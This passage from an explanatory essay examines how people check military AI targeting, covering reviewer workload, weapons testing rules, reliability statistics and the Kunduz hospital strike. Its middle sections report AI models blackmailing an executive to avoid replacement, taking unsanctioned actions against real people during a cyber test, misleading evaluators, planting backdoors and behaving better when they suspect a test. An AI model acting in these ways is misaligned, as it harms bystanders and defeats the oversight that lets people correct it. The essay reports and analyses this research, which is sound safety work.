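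Outsiders cannot settle this without the army's records. But if commanders set a threshold that allows one wrong name in ten, a reviewer who passes those names may be doing what her superiors asked, with no bias of her own. The fault would then lie with the commanders, and training her to be more sceptical would achieve little unless they also changed the threshold.

### A thousand recommendations a day

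In a hypothetical case, a system produces 1,000 recommendations a day, 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each can check them all in 5.6 hours, within one working day. If she catches 30% of the errors, 70 still pass. Spending five minutes on each would take 83 hours, a day's work for about ten reviewers.

An army may be unwilling to supply reviewers, because saving staff is one of the reasons to buy targeting software, and adding reviewers would undo some of the saving. Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate that an American corps using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, needed about twenty people to match a targeting cell that had more than two thousand in 2003.

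The extra time may not help much either. Suppose that 40 of the 100 errors are visible in the evidence the machine supplies, for example because the picture clearly shows a lorry. The other 60 look right, perhaps because the picture is a day old or the building has a second entrance on a street outside the camera's view. A reviewer who has only the machine's evidence will miss those 60 however long she looks. Lengthening each review from 20 seconds to five minutes would therefore add nearly 78 hours of work and catch at most ten more errors.

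If the reviewers also had a second source that the machine did not use, such as a fresh satellite picture or a call to a nearby unit, and it exposed half of the hidden errors, they could catch 70 errors and let 30 pass. The second source has to fail in different ways from the first. If the new satellite picture goes through the same recognition model, the model will probably repeat the mistake. The Patriot crew's electronic challenge came from separate equipment, but it failed at the same moment as the classification, so it seemed to confirm the mistaken classification.

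Refusals also take time. If approving takes one click but each refusal requires ten minutes explaining it to a superior, then refusing 40 recommendations takes nearly seven hours, which a reviewer with a quota will soon notice. She will also refuse some correct recommendations, and if she refuses 5% of the 900 correct ones, the force loses 45 lawful strikes a day. Commanders usually notice missing strikes more easily than mistaken ones that nobody investigates.

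The difficulty remains even with better machines. At 99% accuracy there would be only ten errors a day, but the reviewer would see 99 good recommendations for every bad one. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. If the reviewer then caught only one error in ten, nine a day would get through. That is far fewer than 70, but nearly all the improvement would have come from the machine's higher accuracy.

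### Programmers and debate judges

Civilians now approve machines' actions on a large scale. A coding agent, which writes and runs software on a user's computer, typically asks permission before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. The company saw this partly as a sign of fatigue, since people who approve requests all day stop reading them.

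That is plausible, but the approval rate can't show it. If 93% of the requests were harmless, perfect reviewers would also approve 93%. Users who approved 93% of requests at random would let through about 93% of the harmful ones. Telling these two groups apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, which the approval rate doesn't show. Likewise, an air force's statement that its officers refuse one strike in ten doesn't show whether they refuse the right ones.

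An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that users relied less on approvals as they gained experience. New users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, much as Patriot crews had. Hawley thinks people do that job badly, but a programmer can usually stop for an hour, run a test or restore yesterday's version, so she loses little by refusing a recommendation, and many of her mistakes do little damage.

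Scalable oversight is meant for harder cases than these, and experiments on debate are somewhat encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges answered questions about stories they were not allowed to read. They were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate between two AI models that had read the story. The debaters could quote the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine, which gave judges a little evidence that did not depend on either model's honesty. An earlier experiment with a single round of written arguments had found no benefit, so the details of the procedure seem to matter a lot.

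An AI critic that gives a verdict along with its reasons has a similar weakness to the operator's screen. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested ways of helping people check factual claims. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its label, explanation and confidence. Showing them only the search results and evidence it had found led to more appropriate trust. This suggests removing the confidence score from the radar operator's screen and showing her more of the surroundings, perhaps from several angles. Checking would take her longer, and if she has only ten seconds, she might do better with the score.

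Training can make the reviewer's job even harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained models on people's approval of their answers, a standard method, and then gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge the results. The models became more convincing but no more accurate, and evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24% on a reading task and 18% on a programming task. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but wrong answers that looked right had earned approval during training.

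A military could produce this effect by accident. If engineers retrain the planning model on records of which strikes operators approved, they reward whatever gets approved, including errors that look good on the screen. Approval would then become the kind of proxy alignment researchers warn about, and operators would approve a larger share of strikes while catching fewer mistakes. None of the studies of military reviewers looked for this, because the machines in them gave random advice and did not learn from the reviewers' answers.

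### Stakes without measurements, measurements without stakes

The judges in these debates risked only a wrong answer about a short story. The cadets got a small course credit for taking part, and Holbrook and colleagues' participants knew that no missile would be fired, although they said they took the task seriously. It is hard to say whether real danger would make people check more carefully or make them grateful for anything that sounds certain.

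Military records cover decisions with real stakes, but they almost never show how accurately people checked the machine's recommendations. Investigators of the Patriot shootings could count two wrong shots. To measure how well the crews checked, they would also need the number of false alarms that crews recognised and stopped, and nobody has published that for 2003. For Lavender, even the number of wrong recommendations is disputed.

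Airports test their screeners by inserting pictures of imaginary weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and recording how many the screeners spot. An air force could do the same in exercises by mixing known errors into the list of radars and recording how many the operators refuse. Some of the errors should look right on the screen, since more time does not help operators catch those. The errors would also need to be rare, because if half the radars on the list are fake, operators will be more suspicious than on an ordinary day.

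Some military researchers think that people shouldn't aim to check individual recommendations. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that the usual idea of human control assumes unsophisticated machines and a supervisor who micromanages them. They want commanders to treat capable machines somewhat like subordinates, by stating the purpose of an operation, setting limits and leaving the details to the machines. The operator would then have far fewer decisions to make. But in the Australian doctrine they draw on, a commander's trust depends on the subordinate's competence at the task, so somebody still has to find out whether the machine is competent.

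The cadets seem to have understood this. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was human made little difference. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An operator who trusts a recognition model because it has passed its tests is relying on whoever designed those tests.

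## What testing before use can and cannot show

Before a new weapon reaches its operators, lawyers decide whether anyone could use it lawfully, testers measure how it performs, and senior officials decide whether the evidence is good enough. AI companies also test their models before release, but some models can distinguish a test from real work, a problem weapons testers have rarely had to consider.

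### Lawyers, testers and senior officials

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the states that have joined it to review each new weapon and determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A lawyer reviewing a new type of bullet asks whether it causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. The radar drones are harder to review. Their ability to distinguish a radar from a civilian object depends on how often, and where, the recognition model makes mistakes, so the lawyer needs test results from the engineers. The article doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and outsiders seldom see one.

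The United States has not joined the protocol, but its military reviews weapons anyway. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets the rules for autonomous ones. Some weapons need only the ordinary approvals, such as semi-autonomous weapons and supervised guns that protect a ship's crew from a sudden missile attack. The drones in the radar mission need senior approval as well. An air force could skip that step if it intended to use the same drones only against radars its planners had picked out, but a commander who later wanted to send them after any radar they could find would have to get senior approval first.

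Senior officials approve such a weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They check that the weapon will stay within the area and time its commander sets, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it cannot. They also check that testing plans exist and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman check what the testers have demonstrated. They also require a completed legal review, trained operators, and a way to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail.

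The directive requires tests to show that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which for the radar drones would surely include decoys and jamming. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and show that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct any they find later. This last requirement concerns how quickly people can change the software between missions. It resembles a test of corrigibility but isn't one, since a planner that had learned to fly where no recall could reach it might pass.

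The directive doesn't set a pass mark. It requires developers to minimise failures, which it explains as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. Some such qualification is needed, because a drone could avoid all unintended engagements by never firing, but somebody still has to choose the acceptable level. Human Rights Watch (2023) similarly complained that the directive does not explain what an "appropriate level" of human judgement is or who decides.

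Officials also have to decide for themselves when a retrained weapon needs fresh approval. A modified weapon needs it if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. An air force that retrains its recognition model every month could reasonably argue each time that the change was small, and after a year the model might have little in common with the one the officials approved. The directive requires further testing after changes, which should catch some of this cumulative change.

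The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A provision listed by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and explain it, in a classified annex if necessary. The public learns much less. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, a spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon.

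Britain's policy, JSP 936 (*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*), which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to AI across the armed forces, not only to weapons. The planning model would fall under it even if it only ranked targets for a person, whereas the American directive covers only weapon systems. JSP 936 makes a named senior officer in each main defence organisation answerable for responsible AI, and it expects teams to manage risks throughout a system's life. Like the directive, it leaves individual projects to set the numbers.

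### A revision nobody outside has seen

In June 2026 the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews afterwards. Within a week, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* quotes Gallego's warning that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an accident, because American forces could lose the use of an ally's bases after a friendly-fire disaster.

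The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No revised text seems to have become public by early December, so it is unclear what the revision changes or whether the Pentagon has finished it. Meanwhile, Congress may write part of the old policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 includes the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Someone would still have to decide which levels are appropriate.

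The Pentagon is in a hurry to set up a new headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans for it to begin work by October 2027. The milestones Vincent lists concern staffing, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander. None concerns testing, although a one-page memo is bound to leave things out.

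There are also fewer people to do the checking. Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 so that the people developing a weapon would not be the only ones judging it. Under the directive, the office sets standards for realistic trials, approves the test plans of the largest programmes, and decides what data to collect once a weapon is in service. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to about 45, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services run most of the trials, so the number of trials may not fall, but the cut leaves fewer independent people to read test plans and notice problems, such as every test site having the same kind of ground.

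### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose the testers send the recognition model a long series of objects, and it classifies every one correctly. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To say with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000, the testers need enough trials that a model failing exactly that often would get through all of them no more than 5% of the time:

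0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,740. Thirty trials without a failure, which might be a respectable number of live flights, rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the reliability sought, so a target of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. For the most critical aircraft software, engineers aim for one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Testing alone cannot feasibly show this, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

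What counts as a trial also matters. If forty drones each examine 150 objects during the half-hour radar mission, they make 6,000 classifications, and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per object would mean six mistakes per mission. The air force might prefer to count each mission as one trial, but 3,000 forty-drone missions would take 1,500 hours of flying for every version of the software.

Simulation and reusing pictures from earlier flights are both much cheaper, but they don't necessarily provide independent trials. Suppose the testers collect 3,000 pictures at thirty sites, 100 at each. If the model's mistakes depend mainly on the site (its soil, say, or its vegetation), the testers have closer to thirty independent trials than 3,000, and the 9.5% figure is more appropriate.

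The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose every radar in the tests stood on freshly cleared ground and the model found them all, but it misses 20% of radars among bushes. If a tenth of the enemy's radars are among bushes, the model will miss 2% of all radars, twenty times the limit the tests seemed to establish. A model that detects cleared ground will also attack building sites. More trials of the same kind would make everyone more confident without revealing either error, because they include no radars among bushes and no building sites.

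In war, an enemy who discovers a weakness in a weapon will create the conditions that expose it. An ordinary failure rate doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if bad conditions arise by chance. Testers can guess at countermeasures and try them out, but they can't put a meaningful percentage on how clever the enemy will be.

An enemy might even have planted the weakness. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, at New York University, trained a model to classify American road signs, using pictures they had tampered with. It did well on ordinary test pictures but classified stop signs with a small sticker as speed limit signs. A recognition model trained on pictures from an enemy could likewise pass 3,000 trials and then fail to recognize any radar with the enemy's chosen mark painted on its roof.

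### Models that recognise a test

The calculation also assumes that the thing under test behaves as it will in use. This assumption usually goes unstated because it is obviously true of most equipment, but it can fail even for a fairly simple machine, as the Volkswagen scandal showed in 2015. The company had installed software in its diesel cars that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that deception into the software, whereas alignment researchers worry about models that come to recognise tests without anyone having intended it.

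Language models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. That model is now old, and newer ones may well do better.

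A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. The clearest numbers on this come from an Anthropic experiment that Aengus Lynch and colleagues published in June 2025. They gave a model control of a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. In another, the researchers first asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that the situation was a test.

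All of those runs were tests, so the comparison is between two beliefs, not between testing and real use. The model's stated conclusion may also have been a result of whatever made it behave well, rather than the cause of the good behavior. Even so, a company that had seen only the second group of runs would have greatly underestimated how badly the model behaves when it thinks its actions have real consequences.

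Training can make it hard to tell whether a model has improved or has only become better at recognizing tests. Later in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions such as hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the trained model also mentioned more often that somebody might be testing it, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made it behave better. An unknown share of the improvement might therefore disappear outside the laboratory.

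A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was normal in these tests at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No harm resulted.

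In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things. The paper advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. That seems right, because an invalid excuse that the model's own answers contradict is a poor reason to discount what the model did.

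Anthropic has found four more cases in its own records, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A testing partner told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the open internet by mistake. The models were wrong because people had misinformed them. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. It later searched about 481 million and found no others as serious. Such incidents therefore appear to be rare among its tests, although the search relied partly on Claude to read the transcripts.

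Newer models behave better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being watched.

None of this applies to the recognition model in the radar mission, which cannot represent whether it is being tested. It can still respond differently to simulated pictures because their shadows are too sharp or their backgrounds too clean, and testers can look for that by comparing its responses to simulated and real pictures of the same object. A planner trained by trial and error is an intermediate case. It might come to rely on a quirk of the simulator, such as enemy radars that always switch on at the same moment, and so do better in tests than in war without representing the difference between them. Full evaluation awareness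 requires a general-purpose model, trained on enough text about military exercises to recognise signs of one, such as invented place names and overly tidy intelligence reports. An air force that used such a model to help plan the mission would have to worry about both simulator quirks and evaluation awareness.

### Language models in simulated crises

For general-purpose models, a few researchers have simulated the decisions that worry people most. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run an imaginary country for fourteen days. Each day, every country chose from a list of actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. A version of GPT-4 that had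 not yet been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm was the most violent. All five models are now outdated, and no ministry would have used that version of GPT-4 for advice.

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, repeated the exercise with stronger models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No model chose to surrender or give way fully, though the rules allowed it. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when a deadline approached, so a tester who had tried only open-ended games would have thought it safe.

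That last finding is probably the most useful, because it doesn't depend on how realistic the games were. As with the radar among the bushes, a condition that the tests left out made most of the difference.

The 95% is much harder to interpret. Payne's models played each other, and without people playing the same scenarios it is hard to tell how much of the violence came from the models and how much from a game about nuclear rivals on the brink of war. Twenty-one games among three models is also a small sample. Models learn from text in which stories about nuclear crises often end badly, and they may have treated the game as one more story. If so, the results could overstate how violent their advice to a real general would be. The results could also understate it, if a model recognised a safety test and acted with more restraint than usual, and the experiments don't show which happened.

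The two experiments do give a reason to test a model in the role it will have. Neither resembles the task of finding radars, and a recognition model can't escalate a conflict. A language model that proposes options to a headquarters could, if officers got used to picking from its list and the list never included waiting.

### Arguments that a system is safe

Test results alone don't settle whether to use a weapon. Somebody has to explain why tests at particular sites justify using it in the place where it will be deployed. Engineers in several dangerous industries have to put this kind of explanation in writing as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators required safety cases for nuclear plants and, after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, for offshore installations.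 The Ministry of Defence also asks for them.

A safety case for the radar mission might claim that the drones will strike only air-defence radars, to within an agreed error rate, in the area the commander has marked. Narrower claims would sit under that one, for instance that the recognition model meets the error rate on terrain like this, and that the drones return when the timer runs out. Each claim needs evidence. Writing the case out makes "terrain like this" a separate claim, so a reader can ask what supports it.

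Safety cases can fail badly. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling, and all fourteen people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod that was supposed to find this kind of danger. The ministry's contractor, BAE Systems, had largely prepared it, and it was finished the year before the fire.

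Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards it had listed open and more than 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, hired as the independent adviser, did not properly check the reports. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but shorten the documents and call them "risk cases", so that their writers would start by looking for danger.

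The aircraft's thirty-year flying record showed that this sort of fire was uncommon, but it could not show that the aircraft was safe. People also stopped looking for hazards because of that record.

AI companies have adopted the method over the past few years. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, takes the same approach at greater length. Its section on misalignment lists eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that they are very unlikely to have severe and widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment.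 Its stated limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company thinks. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, the model whose safety is in question.

Different lines of evidence that a model is safe support each other only to the extent that they can fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide it from testers, and a 10% chance that it could then get past the company's monitoring. If these chances are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. But a model that is good at hiding from testers is probably good at hiding from monitors too. If the same skill defeats both, the chance is closer to 1 in 100, and the monitoring adds almost no evidence of safety.

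METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low in a report published in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the company's methods would detect a rise in the risk.

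This compares well with the Nimrod, whose independent adviser raised no such objection. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic in May, finding that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. But the October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its own report, like an aircraft inspector who could read only the manufacturer's description of the aircraft, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

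Unlike METR, Pentagon officials can refuse to let a weapon into service. But nobody outside the government can read their reasons and disagree with them, as anyone can with Anthropic's reasons.

If METR is right about why the risk was low, the conclusion won't hold for long, because an argument based on what a model can't yet do weakens with each stronger model. The Nimrod's record at least concerned an aircraft that changed little from year to year. In November METR published a second review, this time with extensive access to Anthropic's private data, on whether the company's models might speed up AI research dangerously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

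## How a military strike is checked, step by step

After a weapon has passed its tests and entered service, people still have to check each strike they make with it. They decide whether the target is lawful and worth attacking, look for civilians nearby, take legal advice, get an officer's approval, and find out afterwards what the strike did. We can call these steps targeting assurance. Most of them predate military AI, and they apply to an ordinary bomb as much as to the radar drones.

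The United States has published more about its procedures than most countries. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual from the country's most senior officers, describes a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, analysts match weapons to them, the commander decides, units plan and carry out the attacks, and assessors study the results. The Joint Chiefs' *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) covers protected places and expected harm to civilians. Two newer editions have replaced it, so some details may have changed. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes a similar cycle and uses the American method of estimating civilian harm.

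| Stage | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and validation | Intelligence on what a place or group does for the enemy | The commander or a validation board | A list of approved targets, some with restrictions |
| No-strike list | Reports of hospitals, schools and other protected places | The regional commander | A list to compare with every target |
| Positive identification | Sensor readings, sightings, intelligence | Staff beforehand, the crew or a controller during the attack | Reasonable certainty about what the object is and where it is |
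| Collateral damage estimation | The target's surroundings, the weapon, population data | An analyst estimates, the commander decides | A rating of low or high, sometimes with a casualty estimate |
| Legal advice | The target file and the rules for the operation | A lawyer advises, the commander decides | Advice, which should go on record |
| Approval | Everything above | An officer whose rank rises with the expected harm | An order to attack, change the plan or drop it |
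| Abort | New information during the attack | The crew, a controller or the commander | A cancelled or suspended attack |
| Damage assessment | Video and reports from the strike | Intelligence and operations staff | An estimate of the damage, and advice on whether to strike again |
| Investigation | Records, interviews, outside allegations | An officer the command appoints | Findings, and sometimes discipline or new procedures |

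### Planned strikes

Suppose planners find an enemy radar on satellite pictures and want to bomb it on Thursday. Military doctrine calls this *deliberate targeting*. Analysts compile a file on what the radar contributes to the air-defence network. A commander or a board then validates the target by confirming that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the *rules of engagement*. These rules are a force's own orders about when it may shoot, and they can be stricter than the law but not looser.

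A commander who suspects that analysts have misunderstood a target can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this optional because the agencies could not vet every target. The commander may attack regardless of their answer. The extra scrutiny therefore goes to targets that somebody already doubts. If a file wrongly listed a building as a barracks and recorded no doubt about it, nobody would think to send it to the agencies.

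Files also go out of date. The pictures that analysts use to look for civilians should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander agrees and nothing seems to have changed. Analysts could therefore miss a family that moved in the day after the last picture was taken.

The *no-strike list* records places that nobody may attack, such as hospitals, schools, refugee camps and places of worship. Staff must check every target against the latest version before an attack. In the radar mission, a commander could add the civilian airport. Adding a place is deliberately easy, and staff may do it before they have verified the place. Normally, only the regional commander or an authorised deputy can remove one, with a record of the time and reason. Even if an enemy misuses a hospital, the attacking force must give a warning and, where appropriate, time to comply before it attacks.

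The Joint Chiefs of Staff let attackers skip the formal removal if intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the place and the attack is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from there. But troops under fire are quite likely to be wrong about where it is coming from. The list can also fail because somebody enters the wrong coordinates, a clinic opens without anyone reporting it, or the latest version doesn't reach the crew.

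*Positive identification* means establishing that the object about to be struck is a lawful target. NATO defines the standard as "reasonable certainty", without giving a percentage, and separates the object's function from its location. A crew may know exactly what it is looking for but be looking at the wrong building. This stage probably matters most, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge in a footnote that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets.

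Allies disagree about what to do when they are unsure whether a target is lawful. NATO doctrine presumes in such cases that a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that this presumption might require more certainty than combat allows. The Pentagon moved closer to its allies in July 2023, when it revised its law-of-war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

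*Collateral damage estimation* comes next. The analyst has to answer five questions:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Is that excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a more senior officer have to decide?

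The analysis has five levels. If the rating at any level is low, the analysis ends and the attackers must keep to that level's conditions. If the rating is high, the analyst goes on to the next level, which uses more detailed information and imposes tighter restrictions. The analyst estimates the number of casualties only at the fifth level.

All of this depends on the answer to the first question. Suppose analysts estimate that bombing 100 command posts will harm no civilians, which would be correct if all 100 were command posts. If five are actually homes with ten people in each, the strikes could kill fifty people. The method also leaves out weapons that malfunction, secondary explosions, and passers-by nobody could have predicted. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge these limits and warn commanders not to treat the estimates as exact.

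Strikes expected to cause more harm need approval from more senior officials. For years, an operation's orders could include a "casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian casualties above which the local commander could not approve a strike. The decision then went to someone more senior, in some cases the defence secretary or the president. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed the value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights until that year and later worked for Human Rights Watch, objects that without a number, commanders don't have to discuss what harm is acceptable. The Pentagon considers its process rigorous enough without one. A cut-off can also do harm if commanders come to treat any strike below it as permitted, but removing it makes it harder for outsiders to ask why a particular strike was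 not referred to a more senior official.

NATO says lawyers should take part from the start and may ask for more intelligence before they advise. The commander remains responsible for the decision, and staff should keep formal records of the advice. A lawyer who has only the target file can't do much about an error in it. If the file identifies a clinic as a command post, the lawyer may give advice that would be correct only for a command post.

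The duty to call off an attack if the facts change still applies after approval, but someone has to notice the change and reach the crew in time. After the strike, assessors estimate what the weapon did to the target. If they ask only whether the bomb destroyed the building, they will count a strike on the wrong building as a success. American doctrine therefore includes a separate assessment of collateral damage, and NATO adds a system for tracking civilian casualties.

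### When the target will not wait

Many targets appear with little warning, so staff have to complete the same stages in hours or minutes. In military doctrine, this is *dynamic targeting*. Staff find a possible target, determine its identity and position, track it, decide whether and how to attack, carry out the attack and assess the results. One armed aircraft can sometimes do nearly all of this.

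The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the same general standards to apply to urgent targets but accept that staff may know less about them. They count a target as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it. One weakness of this sensible standard is that the people in a hurry also decide how much intelligence is enough. For a few targets, such as a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force, the commander may accept a higher risk in advance.

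The estimate of civilian harm is also less thorough. A controller on the ground or the aircrew may make a "field" estimate, usually by word of mouth, instead of a certified analyst at a headquarters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "a degraded mode" and want someone in the approval chain to have the full qualification. Troops defending themselves have even more freedom, because neither the American method nor NATO's procedures limit the right of self-defence.

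Human Rights Watch investigated the results of such haste after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces had made fifty air strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders, often locating them by their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within about a hundred metres. The strikes killed dozens of civilians but none of the leaders.

The radar mission doesn't fully fit either category. On paper it resembles a planned strike, but the drone identifies each target in flight, under the conditions of an urgent strike. If it finds a radar with a bus parked beside it, no person makes even a field estimate.

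### A hospital on the list

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, while Afghan forces with American support were trying to retake the city from the Taliban. Doctors Without Borders (MSF), which ran the hospital, counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. The crew meant to attack an Afghan intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had reportedly occupied (Stars and Stripes, 2016).

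MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to the military, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. But the aircraft had taken off at short notice without the list in its onboard systems, according to PBS.

Identification failed next. General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, said in November 2015 that the crew had received the right coordinates. They had moved the aircraft away after they thought a missile was fired at it, and from that distance its sensors pointed to an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched their description of the target and chose the hospital. It was a quarter of a mile from the real target, according to the Bangor Daily News (2016). The soldier directing them from the ground thought they were looking at the Taliban compound. Doctors Without Borders later asked what description the Afghan forces had given and how it could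 have matched a hospital.

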